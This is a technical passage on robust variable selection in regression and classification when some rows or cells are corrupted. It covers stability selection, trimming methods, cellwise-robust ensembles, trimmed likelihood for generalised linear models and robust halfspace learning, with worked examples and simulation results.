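The analyst knows n and p and can calculate the required sample size for several plausible values of k. If the table has too few rows even when the constants are ignored, there is no reason to expect the guarantee to apply. The analyst can also estimate the features' tails and correlations, preferably from verified rows if there are enough of them. Estimates from the suspect table need to be resistant to outliers.

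Incoherence depends on the true support, which is unknown. An analyst can calculate it for a candidate list by regressing each excluded feature on the selected ones. If the absolute coefficients in one of these regressions sum to more than 1, that is a warning that the lasso could confuse the excluded feature with the selected ones even on clean data. A low sum is less informative because the candidate list may be wrong.

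The noise level is harder to determine. *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) points out that the lasso's penalty should depend on it, although nobody observes the noise directly. The paper proposes an easier-to-tune method for data with outliers in the responses and heavy-tailed noise. Repeated measurements of the same sample, if available, give separate evidence about measurement noise.

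Other assumptions can't be verified from the suspect table. The smallest true coefficient is unknown, and so is Barik and Honorio's gap ρ, which depends on residuals from the true model. Chen and colleagues stress that data alone can never show that fewer than half of the rows are corrupt. The limit on corrupt rows has to come from knowing how the data were collected, such as the rate of sample swaps in a laboratory or the number of outside contributors.

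A simulation can partly stand in for the missing constants. The analyst keeps the real feature table, chooses a small set of features and coefficients, generates responses from them, and then corrupts some rows in ways that seem plausible. Repeating this with weaker coefficients and more bad rows shows where a method starts to miss features or select false ones. The result applies only to the kinds of corruption tried, and any bad feature values already in the table remain there. But the simulation uses the actual n, p and correlations, and it can show that a method fails at a corruption rate the formula seems to allow.

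## Checking a selection by resampling, and handling corrupted cells

Few real tables are large enough for the recovery theorems to apply, so analysts need a way to check a selection using the table itself. One check is to repeat the selection on many random subsets of the rows and count how often each feature appears. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this idea into a general procedure:

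1. Draw B random subsamples, each containing half of the rows. B = 100 is a common choice.
2. Run the same selection method, such as the lasso, on each subsample.
3. For each feature, compute its selection frequency, the share of the B models that include it.
4. Keep the features whose frequency reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. Alternatively, keep a fixed number of features with the highest frequencies.

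"Stability Selection" tests selection by resampling on 115 samples of a bacterium, with 4,088 genes as features and vitamin B2 production as the response. The experiment left six genes intact and shuffled the rest across samples, which destroyed any link between the shuffled genes and the response. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. Ranking genes by how often they were selected across resamples put four intact genes at the top. A version that also randomised the lasso itself ranked all six intact genes above every shuffled gene.

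The procedure comes with a limit on false selections. If each subsample model contains s features on average, out of p, and the threshold is π, the expected number of irrelevant features in the final list is at most

s² / ((2π − 1)p)

With s = 30, p = 4,088 and π = 0.9, the limit is 0.28. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) draws the subsamples in pairs, with no rows shared within a pair, and shows that the limit then holds for any number of pairs.

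The limit assumes that the selection method treats all irrelevant features alike and does no worse than random guessing. Poisoning that promotes one chosen feature violates the first assumption, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold under such poisoning.

### What a few bad rows do to the frequencies

With B subsamples, a single subsample can change a feature's selection frequency by at most 1/B, however extreme its rows are. But each row appears in about half of the subsamples, so one bad row can affect about half of the models. If 2 of 200 rows are bad and each subsample has 100 rows, the share of subsamples with no bad rows is (100/200) × (99/199), or about 25%. With 5 bad rows, it is about 3%.

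The eight-row dataset from earlier, in which only x₁ is relevant, shows both outcomes. It has 70 possible subsamples of four rows, and the table gives the number in which the lasso selects each feature, using the same penalty as before. The ranges arise because the two features are indistinguishable in one or two subsamples.

| Altered responses | Clean subsamples | x₁ selected | x₂ selected |
|---|---|---|---|
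| One, to −14 | 35 | 68–70 | 34–36 |
| Two, to −6 each | 15 | 36–38 | 54–56 |

Whether one or two responses are altered, the lasso selects only x₂ on the full table. With one altered response, stability selection with a threshold of 0.6 corrects the mistake and returns only x₁. With two, it returns only x₂, at a frequency of nearly 80%, which makes the wrong answer look well supported.

The selection frequencies also don't show the signs of the coefficients. With one altered response, x₁ has a negative coefficient in nearly half of the models, although its true coefficient is 2. Recording the signs as well as the selections would reveal this.

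Smaller subsamples are more likely to contain no bad rows. If 2 of 200 rows are bad, about 81% of 20-row subsamples contain neither. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, extended the theory from half-samples to subsamples of any size. Models trained on smaller subsamples have fewer rows to learn from, so they can miss features with weak effects.

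### Counting selections is safer than averaging coefficients

Werner considers a table of 200 rows, 90 of them bad, and an estimator with a breakdown point of 50%. The estimator holds on the full table because only 45% of the rows are bad. The analyst then draws 100 resamples of 100 rows each, with replacement. Each resample has an 82% probability of containing few enough bad rows for the estimator to tolerate, so about 18 of the 100 will contain too many. The chance that all 100 are safe is about two in a billion.

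If the analyst averages the coefficients across resamples, one unsafe resample can move the average arbitrarily far, so resampling makes a robust estimator fragile. Selection frequencies are bounded, so 18 bad models out of 100 can change each frequency by at most 18 percentage points. A feature with a frequency of 95% would still be selected at least 77% of the time.

The Random Lasso, an earlier method that also fits models to many resamples, lacks this protection because it ranks features by their average coefficients. One huge coefficient on an irrelevant feature can push every relevant feature down the ranking.

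Werner also recommends keeping a fixed number of features instead of using a threshold. Suppose the strongest relevant feature has a selection frequency of 95%, and the irrelevant features that could replace it have 15%. With B = 100 and a threshold of 0.75, the relevant feature is dropped once slightly more than 20 bad models omit it. With a fixed number, an adversary needs slightly more than 40 bad models to push it below the irrelevant features, even if each bad model also selects all of them. However, a fixed number always produces a full list, even when no feature is relevant.

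### The variable selection breakdown point

Werner's breakdown point for variable selection is the level of corruption at which every relevant feature can be kept out of the model. It has a simple upper bound when counted in cells. The bound is calculated for a table with n rows, k response columns and p features, q of which are relevant.

Overwriting the relevant features with zeros takes qn cells, and overwriting the responses takes kn. Either removes all evidence that the relevant features matter, and the table has (p + k)n cells, so the breakdown point is at most

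min(q, k) / (p + k)

With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and one response, this is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The bound holds for every selection method.

It is less alarming than it looks, because reaching it means erasing a whole column. Werner accepts that scattered errors would almost never do this, but notes that a sensor could fail for an entire study, or an attacker who knows the relevant features could replace them with plausible values. Filling a column with noise around its usual mean would be hard to detect.

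The figure is also small partly because it counts corrupted cells across the whole table. Erasing the only response column corrupts 0.1% of the cells but 100% of the responses, and no one would expect a regression to work after that. Hubert and colleagues instead count the share of bad cells within each column. By that measure, some methods tolerate substantial contamination. Cellwise least trimmed squares, which cleans the features and then fits a trimmed regression, has a breakdown point of (n − h + 1)/n, where h is the number of rows the trimmed fit keeps. Given Werner's bound, a low overall error rate is not reassuring until the analyst has checked the response and the important features separately.

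### Trimming whole subsamples

Ordinary stability selection counts every subsample model equally when computing selection frequencies. Werner's trimmed version measures how well each model fits its own subsample, for example by mean squared error. It then discards a chosen share γ of models with the largest errors and computes the frequencies from the rest. This applies the idea of sparse least trimmed squares to whole models instead of rows.

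In the eight-row table with two altered responses, all 15 clean subsamples have a mean squared error of 0.25, and every other subsample has at least 0.5. Discarding 80% of the 70 models leaves 14, all from clean subsamples. At least 13 of these select x₁, the correct feature, and at most one selects x₂.

Trimming can also discard good models. In Werner's example, there are 100 models and a relevant feature whose frequency is 0.2 above the threshold, so 20 bad models are enough to remove it without trimming. If the analyst trims 20 models, removing the feature takes 36 bad models in total when all the trimmed models are bad, but only 16 when they are all good.

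Each model is judged by its error on its own subsample because the rows outside a clean subsample include the outliers, which a good model can predict badly. This criterion rewards overfitting, but it works as long as bad rows are hard to fit. An adversary who makes the bad rows follow a false linear pattern could give the contaminated models small errors, and trimming would then discard the wrong models.

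Werner simulated tables ranging from 50 rows and 25 features to 200 rows and 500 features, each with five relevant features. In the corrupt rows, Werner set the cells of all five relevant features to zero. The main base learner was L₂-boosting, which builds a linear model in small steps, each time adjusting the coefficient of the feature that best fits the current residuals. Every version kept the five features with the highest frequencies, so the number kept matched the true number of relevant features.

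Without trimming, corrupting 2 to 5 rows made a perfect selection very rare. In the largest table, 5 corrupt rows contained 25 bad cells, or about 0.025% of the total. In the smallest table, with a strong signal and 4 corrupt rows, discarding 90% of the models roughly tripled the share of relevant features found. It also cut the frequency of selecting no relevant features to about a tenth.

The benefit faded once more than about 12% of the rows were corrupt in the smallest table, and 7% in the next one. With 6 corrupt rows among 50, only 1% of half-size subsamples are clean, so most models are contaminated even among the best tenth. Without contamination, trimming usually made the selection worse. LogitBoost, a similar method for yes-or-no responses, gave much the same results.

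With sparse least trimmed squares as the base learner, trimming the models helped only when so many rows were corrupt that it also failed on many subsamples. Trimming could help only a little at that level of corruption. In one setting, it lowered the rate of complete failure from 99% to 89%.

In a comparison added to the 2023 journal version, Werner found that ordinary stability selection with sparse least trimmed squares nearly always beat trimmed stability selection with L₂-boosting when the signal was strong. Heavily trimmed boosting found more of the relevant features when the signal was weak. Trimming is therefore most useful for noisy tables with a little contamination, especially if a robust base learner would take too long to run.

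### When the bad cells are scattered

Subsampling and trimming rely on finding clean rows, which are scarce when bad cells are scattered over a wide table. With 1% bad cells and 100 features, about 63% of rows contain at least one bad cell. Trimming a quarter of the rows is therefore not enough, and a subsample of 100 rows has almost no chance of being clean.

Hubert and colleagues show that corrupted cells can defeat a large class of regression methods. These methods share two properties with least squares: adding a linear function of the features to the response adds that function's coefficients to the fitted ones, and rescaling the response rescales the coefficients. For any method with both properties, the breakdown point is at most about 1/(p + 1) of the cells in each column, where p is the number of features. With 100 features this is about 1%, just enough to put one bad cell in every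 row.

Cellwise methods also have to identify the bad cells, and checking each column for extreme values finds only some of them. In a dataset of 297 cars, Hubert and colleagues point to a Ssangyong Rodius with an acceleration time of zero seconds, an obvious error. A Fiat 500 Abarth has a width that is normal for cars in general but small for a car with its top speed and acceleration. The Detect Deviating Cells (DDC) algorithm predicts each cell from the other columns and flags those that differ greatly from the prediction, including this width. A flagged value may be correct, so an analyst should inspect it before replacing it.

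Cleaning the table before fitting an ordinary model doesn't take into account which cells matter to that model. Hubert and colleagues report that newer methods usually detect harmful cells more accurately by combining detection with fitting.

Models that use fewer features also take in fewer bad cells. If 1% of cells are bad, fewer than 10% of rows have a bad cell among the inputs to a 10-feature model, compared with 63% for a 100-feature model. Christidis and Cohen Freue suggest that this gives their multi-model method some resistance to low levels of cellwise contamination, even though they designed it for bad rows.

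### A cellwise-robust ensemble

Christidis, Pyneeandee and Cohen Freue (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Cellwise-Robust Ensembles for High-Dimensional Data*, combine cell cleaning with several small models. Their method, FSCRE, has four stages:

1. Clean the feature table with a fast version of DDC, which replaces suspicious cells with predicted values. Then limit the influence of any remaining extreme values, including those in the response, and compute all the correlations.
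2. Start K empty models. Each proposes its next feature using a robust form of least angle regression, which needs only the correlations.
3. Test every proposal by cross-validation with the Huber loss. Accept the one that reduces the prediction error most, and remove that feature from the pool so that no other model can use it. Repeat stages 2 and 3 until the best improvement is too small.
4. Fit an MM-estimator to each model's features, using the cleaned data, and average the K predictions.

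The final MM-estimators guard against whole rows that are still outlying after the cleaning.

The simulations used 50 rows and 500 features. Of the features, 50, 100 or 200 were relevant, with strong correlations within groups of relevant features. Between 5% and 10% of the feature cells were corrupted, and in some settings a tenth of the rows were too. Some corrupted cells had extreme values, while others looked normal individually but distorted the correlations.

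The comparison included the elastic net, with and without DDC cleaning, and Sparse Shooting S, which updates one coefficient at a time with a robust regression. The table gives the range of each method's average rank (1 is best) across four groups of settings.

| Method | Prediction error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 3.6–4.8 | 3.1–5.8 | 4.5–5.9 |
| Elastic net after DDC cleaning | 2.0–3.7 | 3.1–3.9 | 4.3–5.5 |
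| Sparse Shooting S | 6.4–7.0 | 1.4–1.8 | 1.0–1.1 |
| FSCRE with one model | 3.4–4.7 | 5.2–6.0 | 1.9–2.0 |
| FSCRE with ten models | 1.0–1.2 | 1.2–1.6 | 3.0–3.1 |

FSCRE predicted best, but Sparse Shooting S matched its recall and had the best precision. These results favour Sparse Shooting S for an analyst who wants a list of relevant features, even though it predicted poorly. Adding models to FSCRE raised recall but lowered precision, and Christidis and colleagues recommend using 5 to 10.

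They also predicted the level of the oestrogen receptor protein ER-α in breast tumours from the activity of 500 genes, training on 50 tumours at a time. The gene ESR1 encodes this protein, so a good selection should include it. In each of 50 random splits, they used an elastic net to find the 30 most important genes, then put extreme values in 15% of those genes' training cells. The table shows how often each method selected ESR1.

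| Method | Original data | With planted cells |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 52% | 38% |
| Elastic net after DDC cleaning | 54% | 32% |
| FSCRE | 90% | 84% |

The elastic net's prediction error hardly changed, probably because it replaced the corrupted genes with correlated ones. This is another case in which problems with the feature list can't be detected from accuracy. Sparse Shooting S often failed to converge on these data and predicted badly, which weakens the case for using it on real gene data.

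The test somewhat favours FSCRE, because the planted errors targeted the genes the elastic net relied on. As in the eye-tissue test, FSCRE's ten models together could also include more genes than a single model could. Still, FSCRE's lead was already large on the original data, and ESR1 gives an independent reason to think the selection was right.

### How to read an unstable selection

Instability often comes from correlated features rather than contamination. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, studied tables with several noisy measurements of the same hidden quantity. The lasso tends to select one of them at random in each subsample, so with ten equally good measurements, each is selected about 10% of the time. In a simulation with 200 clean rows, the ten measurements were the most useful features for prediction, yet many features with weaker effects were selected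 more often. A selection threshold of 60% could exclude all ten.

The remedy is to count how often a model includes at least one feature from the group. If this frequency is near 100% while each feature's own frequency is low, the data strongly support the group but do not show which member matters. The groups must come from prior knowledge or estimated correlations. If the table may be corrupted, an analyst should estimate the correlations from trusted rows or with a robust method.

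Overall measures of stability have the same problem. Hamer and Dupont (2021), in *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces*, note that instability can prevent experts from interpreting the selected features. They propose an index that gives credit when two models select different features that make the same contribution to the predictions.

A stable selection can still be wrong. In one set of experiments by Shin and Park, the selected features and their coefficients barely changed across parts of the data or levels of contamination, yet the method never recovered exactly the right set of features.

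The subsample models can help distinguish contamination from correlation without fitting any more models. For each row, the analyst compares how often a feature is selected in the subsamples that contain the row with how often it is selected in those that do not. In the eight-row table with one altered response, the lasso selects x₂ in at least 34 of the 35 subsamples that contain the altered row and in at most one of the 35 that do not. If correlated features alone caused the selection to vary, no single row should make such a difference.

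Several bad rows can partly mask one another. With two altered responses, the lasso selects x₂ in at least 34 of the 35 subsamples that contain a given altered row, but also in 20 or 21 of the 35 that do not, because many of those contain the other altered row. With 200 rows and only 100 subsamples, the largest gap between the two selection rates could easily reach 0.3 by chance in clean data, so this check needs 1,000 subsamples or more. Any row that stands out is a candidate for a deletion audit, which refits the model without it. If the bad cells are scattered, there may be no such row, and comparing the selection before and after cellwise cleaning is more informative.

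## Models that pass a weighted sum through a curve or threshold

A linear model's prediction changes in direct proportion to the weighted sum x'β. This does not suit a yes-or-no outcome such as a diagnosis, or a count, which cannot be negative. The simplest remedy is to keep the weighted sum, here called the score, and pass it through a curve.

In a generalised linear model, the analyst chooses the curve in advance. Logistic regression, the main case for yes-or-no responses, uses

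P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x'β))

In logistic regression, a score x'β of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 5 gives 99.3%. Poisson regression uses exp(x'β) as the expected count. In a single-index model, y = g(x'β) + ε, the curve g is unknown. A halfspace uses a threshold, so the label is +1 if x'β + τ is positive and −1 otherwise.

Every feature still has one coefficient, and a feature whose coefficient is zero is irrelevant. If the curve is smooth, the gradient for feature j is g′(x'β)βⱼ. Its size varies with the input, but the ratio between two features' gradients doesn't, so the features rank in the same order for every input. In logistic regression, the linear attribution formula βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) is still exact for the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), because the log-odds equal the weighted sum.

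### Which labels trimming removes

Logistic regression finds the coefficients that make the recorded labels most probable. This is the same as minimising a sum of losses, where a row with score s has a loss of log(1 + exp(−s)) if its label is yes and log(1 + exp(s)) if its label is no. The gradient of row i's loss with respect to coefficient j is xᵢⱼ times the difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for yes, 0 for no). That difference is never larger than 1 in size, so a wrong label has limited influence unless the row also has extreme feature values. The LAD-lasso likewise limits the influence of wrong outcomes but not of extreme feature values.

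The table shows five rows, with losses calculated at the true coefficients.

| Row | Score | Recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label far from the boundary | 5 | No | 5.01 |
| Correct but unlikely label | −1 | Yes | 1.31 |
| Flipped label near the boundary | 0.2 | No | 0.80 |
| Correct label near the boundary | 0.2 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Correct label far from the boundary | 5 | Yes | 0.01 |

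Trimming one row removes the flipped label far from the boundary and keeps the correct label near it. Trimming a second row removes a correct label, because 27% of rows with a score of −1 have the label yes. The flipped label near the boundary stays in because it doesn't look wrong when 45% of rows with that score have the label no.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood

*Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) analyses an algorithm that alternates between trimming rows and fitting the model. The analyst supplies ε, the assumed share of corrupt rows.

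1. Remove the εn rows with the largest responses in absolute value, and set all coefficients to zero.
2. From the remaining rows, keep the (1 − 2ε)n whose responses are most probable under the current coefficients.
3. Refit by maximum likelihood to the kept rows, with an upper limit R on √(Σⱼ βⱼ²).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood barely improves.

Steps 2 and 3 are the concentration step of sparse least trimmed squares, with the lasso penalty removed. Step 1 is useful for counts, where a corrupt value can be enormous. With labels coded 0 and 1, it only removes some of the rows labelled 1. The first round of step 2 is also arbitrary in logistic regression, because every row has the same loss, log 2, when the coefficients are zero.

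The algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution, but Awasthi and colleagues prove that any stopping point is close to the true coefficients if only labels are corrupt, the features are sub-Gaussian and ε is small. The proof uses two facts. First, a bad row can stay in only if its label is at least as probable as those of the good rows left out, since otherwise a swap would raise the likelihood. Second, any large subset of the good rows has nearly the same averages as the whole set, so losing a few good rows does little harm.

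For logistic regression, the coefficient error is of order ε log(1/ε), and no method can do better than order ε. At 5% corruption, ε log(1/ε) is 0.15, ignoring constant factors. As in the linear case, a cut-off recovers the support if every relevant coefficient is more than twice the error. For Poisson regression, the error is of order ε exp(√log(1/ε)), which is 0.28 at 5% corruption, again ignoring constant factors.

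The method's main disadvantage compared with sparse linear theory is that it needs more rows. The number required is proportional to p/ε², where p is the total number of features and ε is the corrupted fraction of the data. At 5% corruption, that is 400 rows per feature, or 8 million rows for 20,000 genes, ignoring constant factors. Because the method has no sparsity penalty, it needs just as many rows when few features are relevant. Under the 2026 guarantee by Maurya and colleagues, which adds a lasso penalty, the required number of rows grows only logarithmically with p.

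### When the features are corrupt too

Trimming by likelihood can fail if an adversary also controls the features. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and one standard Gaussian feature with a true coefficient of 2. The adversary sets one row's feature to −1,000 and its label to yes. At the true coefficient, this row has a loss of 2,000 and would be trimmed first. But an ordinary logistic fit puts the coefficient just below zero, where the planted row has the lowest loss in the table, so trimming that starts from this fit keeps the row.

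Awasthi and colleagues' remedy is to clean the features first. They rescale the features to be uncorrelated with variance 1, apply the same kind of filter as the robust gradient method, and then run the trimmed fit. The error bounds are of the same order as when only the labels are corrupt.

The rescaling requires the covariance matrix of the clean features. Analysts rarely know this matrix, but they could estimate it from a large set of trusted rows, even unlabelled ones. Awasthi and colleagues note that earlier gradient-based methods make weaker assumptions about the features but reach only order √ε error, and that the theory for those methods excludes logistic and Poisson regression.

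### Trimming until the classes separate

Trimming too many rows does a kind of harm in logistic regression that has no counterpart in least squares. Suppose the best classifier is wrong on a share E of clean rows, simply because labels are partly random. *A data driven trimming procedure for robust classification* (2017) shows that trimming a share α lowers its error to

(E − α) / (1 − α)

and that the error is zero once α reaches E. The remaining rows are then perfectly separable. Multiplying all the coefficients by a larger number always improves the fit, so the likelihood has no maximum. The size of the coefficients then depends on the limit R or the penalty instead of the data.

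Over-trimming can also delete a relevant feature. Suppose two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each take the values +1 and −1 and have logistic coefficients of 2 and 0.5. The score always has the sign of x₁, so x₂ never changes which label is more likely. It only affects how often the label disagrees with x₁, which is 7.6% of the time when x₁ and x₂ are equal and 18.2% when they differ. On average, 12.9% of labels disagree, and these rows have the highest losses. Trimming 12.9% of a clean table therefore leaves only rows whose label matches x₁, and a lasso-penalised fit to those rows selects x₁ alone. Sparse least trimmed squares leaves out 25% of rows by default, which would be far too much here.

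The coefficient of x₂ cannot be recovered from the kept rows. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) shows that when some features separate the classes, the coefficients of the others can still be estimated from the rows where the separating combination is exactly zero. Here that combination is x₁ itself, which is never zero, so there are no such rows.

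An analyst can test whether the kept rows are separable and trim less if they are. The test is uninformative when there are more features than rows, because some combination of features then almost always separates the classes, even if some labels are wrong. In that case, the analyst has to rely mainly on the penalty to limit the weights.

### Penalised logistic regression that resists outliers

*Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) warned that outliers can strongly influence which features lasso-type logistic regression selects, and that most penalised methods of the time resisted outliers only in the response. Later methods either remove suspicious rows or give them less weight.

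*Robust adaptive Lasso in high-dimensional logistic regression* (Basu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) uses a loss based on the density power divergence. In effect, it multiplies each row's influence on the fit by the probability of the recorded label raised to a power α, with a correction that keeps the estimate right on clean data. With α = 0.5, the flipped label at a score of 5 gets a weight of √0.0067, or 0.08, and the correct label at 0.2 gets √0.55, or 0.74. The analyst must choose α but need not guess the number of bad rows. An adaptive lasso penalty, whose weight varies by feature, selects the features. On four cancer datasets, the method selected genes and classified patients in a single fit.

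Weights based on labels do not deal with extreme feature values that the fit has already adapted to. *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models* (Bianco, Boente and Chebi, 2019) combines a robust loss with additional weights on the rows and proposes a robust form of cross-validation.

Down-weighting outlying rows is harder when a table has many features. *Robust and sparse estimation methods for high dimensional linear and logistic regression* (2017), which introduces robust versions of the elastic net, points out that uninformative features can hide a row that is unusual in only a few informative ones. For example, with 1,000 independent standardised Gaussian features, a row's squared distance from the centre averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45. Shifting two features by five standard deviations each adds only about 50, so the row looks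 almost ordinary, but it can still distort the coefficients of those two features.

### Selecting wavelengths with mislabelled samples

Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy (2020), in *Robust variable selection for model-based learning in presence of adulteration*, model the features within each class as Gaussian and assign a new sample to the class that makes it most probable. If the classes share a covariance matrix, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, as in logistic regression. Otherwise, the log-odds also include squares and products of the features.

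A feature is relevant in this approach if it helps identify the class, and redundant if it carries only information that the relevant features already provide. One of the two methods adds and removes features one at a time, using a trimmed version of the Bayes information criterion. The other searches for the best set of features of a size chosen in advance. Both discard a fixed share of rows that fit their recorded class badly.

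One simulation used 500 training samples from four classes, with 20 samples mislabelled and 5 outliers added. Of the 16 features, three were relevant, four redundant and nine irrelevant. Every method found the three relevant features in almost every repetition, but the non-robust ones added many others. The robust stepwise method selected exactly the right three in all 100 repetitions. Its test error was 4.1%, compared with 6.9% for non-robust selection. The robust classifier had an error of 5.3% even with all 16 features, so ignoring the bad rows helped more than selecting features with those rows included.

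Outliers damaged the selection more than wrong labels did, since a wrong label leaves the feature values intact. Trimming too little added unnecessary features, while trimming too much did almost no harm, which is the opposite of the logistic example above. One reason is that a Gaussian model estimates means and covariances, which stay finite when the classes separate. The relevant features in this simulation also had large effects, so there was no weak feature like x₂ to lose. Cappozzo and colleagues suggest starting with heavy trimming and reducing it until the selection changes.

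The real data are infrared spectra of four classes of starch, with 215 training samples and 2,901 wavelengths. Four samples were deliberately mislabeled, and both methods identified all four. The stepwise method selected six wavelengths and the other method selected nine, with none in common. But the wavelengths in the two lists were highly correlated, and some were nearly identical, such as 997 cm⁻¹ in one and 998 cm⁻¹ in the other. For such data, a region of the spectrum is more meaningful than a single wavelength.

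The two methods correctly classified 32 and 34 of the 39 unmodified test samples, compared with 31 for a support vector machine. A difference of one to three samples is weak evidence of better accuracy. Identifying the mislabelled samples is the more useful result for feature attribution.

The test set also contained four altered spectra, and the selected wavelengths were enough to flag three of them. The fourth had a spike at a wavelength neither method had selected. The spike could not affect the predictions, but a data-quality check limited to the selected features would miss it.

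### When the curve is unknown

Methods for single-index models often assume that the curve g is monotone, meaning it always rises or always falls. Rank methods, for instance, replace each response with its rank. This limits the effect of a huge response and preserves the order, which is all that matters if g is monotone.

This approach fails even on clean data for a curve such as g(t) = t². Suppose x₁ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the responses y are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products of x₁ and y sum to −8 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 8 = 0, so a lasso gives x₁ a coefficient of zero no matter how many such rows there are. Using ranks doesn't help, because the symmetry remains.

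Soale, Lukman and Ali (2026), in *Robust Dual-Regularized Variable Selection Under Outlier Contamination*, avoid the problem by estimating slopes locally. Their method, smOPG, has two stages, each with its own penalty. For every row i, it first fits a line to the rows near it by minimising

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ |yⱼ − a − b'(xⱼ − xᵢ)| + λ Σₗ |bₗ|

where the weight wᵢⱼ shrinks with the distance between rows i and j. The absolute loss limits the pull of bad responses, and the weights limit the pull of distant rows.

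The slope at row i should be close to g′(xᵢ'β)β, a multiple of β. The second stage stacks the n slopes into a matrix B and looks for the one direction they share, by minimising

‖B − uη'‖² + ξ Σₗ |ηₗ|

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, u is a list of n multipliers whose squares sum to 1, and η is the shared direction. The selected features are those with nonzero entries in η. For g(t) = t², the slopes at −2 and 2 are −4 and 4. They would cancel in an average, but u can have a negative entry for one row and a positive entry for the other, so x₁ is still selected.

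The simulations corrupted 5% of the rows. The table shows results for 50 rows and 10 correlated features, five of them relevant. Each cell gives the share of relevant features selected, followed by the share of irrelevant ones.

| Curve | Method | Unusual features | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Lasso | 100% / 63% | 95% / 61% |
| | Rank lasso | 98% / 61% | 98% / 64% |
| | smOPG | 94% / 5% | 93% / 6% |
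| Exponential | Lasso | 75% / 52% | 57% / 39% |
| | Rank lasso | 69% / 42% | 64% / 39% |
| | smOPG | 62% / 29% | 59% / 26% |
| Cubic | Lasso | 74% / 56% | 74% / 55% |
| | Rank lasso | 98% / 55% | 98% / 56% |
| | smOPG | 74% / 23% | 72% / 21% |
| V-shaped | Lasso | 41% / 36% | 40% / 35% |
| | Rank lasso | 36% / 29% | 37% / 28% |
| | smOPG | 56% / 41% | 58% / 38% |

On the three monotone curves, smOPG selected far fewer irrelevant features, but on the cubic it also missed about a quarter of the relevant ones, while the rank lasso missed almost none. On the V-shaped curve, the lasso and the rank lasso selected relevant features barely more often than irrelevant ones. smOPG did better, but its selections were still unreliable.

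With 1,000 features and 100 rows, the difference was larger. On the cubic with unusual features, smOPG selected about 4.6 features, of which 2.7 were relevant. The rank lasso selected all five relevant features but also 34 irrelevant ones.

These results are weaker evidence about contamination than they seem. The rows with unusual features alone follow the same curve and coefficients as the others, so they are good leverage points. Soale and colleagues also tested bad leverage points, in a third setting where the corrupted rows have both unusual features and bad responses, but every result reported for it is identical to the corresponding bad-response result. Separate simulations would almost never agree so exactly, so one set is probably a copy of the other. It therefore remains unclear how well smOPG handles bad leverage points. Some of smOPG's advantage also arises because the lasso and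 rank lasso used cross-validation, which aims at accurate prediction and tends to keep extra features.

The number of features also limits the theory. Distances between rows depend on all the features, including the irrelevant ones, so the error of each local slope falls very slowly with more rows. By the published formula, halving the squared error takes 16 times as many rows with 10 features and more than 10⁷⁵ times as many with 1,000. Combining the slopes can still find the right features when the individual slopes are inaccurate, but the proof assumes that the errors largely cancel.

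### Influential features of a halfspace

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) studies halfspaces whose features take only the values +1 and −1. In the strong contamination model, also called bounded contamination, an adversary replaces a share η of the rows.

The algorithm first looks for influential features by computing the average of y times xⱼ for each feature (the zⱼ of the eight-row example) and keeping the k features with the largest absolute averages. Every product is +1 or −1, so there are no extreme values to trim, and replacing a share η of the rows moves an average by at most 2η.

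A feature's influence is the probability that flipping its value changes the label. In a halfspace with uniform features, meaning that each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the influence equals the absolute value of the average of yxⱼ in a large clean sample. A feature with a larger coefficient never has a smaller influence, but influence is not proportional to coefficient size. The sign of 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is always the sign of x₁, so x₂ and x₃ have no influence despite their nonzero coefficients. The sign of 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ is a majority vote, so all three features have an influence of one half despite their unequal coefficients.

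Labels alone cannot resolve such differences, so the guarantee is about predictions. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, some halfspace has its k largest coefficients on the selected features and disagrees with the true halfspace on at most a fraction 4ηk of inputs. For k = 10, this bound is 4% of inputs when 0.1% of labels are wrong, and 40%, little better than guessing, when 1% are wrong.

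This method requires the clean features to be uniformly distributed. If y = x₁ and x₂ agrees with x₁ in 98% of rows, the average of yx₂ is 0.96, even though flipping x₂ never changes the label. The method would rank x₂ above every independent feature except x₁. Robust matching pursuit has the same weakness.

After finding the influential features, the algorithm fits their coefficients on a sample so small that it probably contains no bad rows. It removes outliers before fitting the many small coefficients separately. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired accuracy, which no earlier method with a comparable error bound had achieved.

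However, the result is far from practical use. For wrong labels, the bound on classification error is of order η^(1/25), which is 0.83 when η is 1%. For a target error of 10%, the formula for k gives more than 10¹³ features, so the first step would not exclude any. The ranking step alone could still be useful in a randomised experiment that sets each factor by a coin toss, because the features are then uniform by design.

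### What is lost compared with a linear model

In a linear model, dropping a feature leaves the coefficients of uncorrelated features unchanged in a large sample, but in a logistic model those coefficients change. Suppose two independent features with values +1 and −1 each have a coefficient of 2, and contamination causes a feature-selection method to miss x₂. When x₁ = 1, the probability of a yes is 98.2% or 50%, depending on x₂. The average is 74.1%, or log-odds of 1.05. The coefficient of x₁ falls from 2 to 1.05, and its attributions shrink by almost half even though its own data are sound. For the same reason, comparing the sizes of logistic coefficients between models that use different features can mislead.

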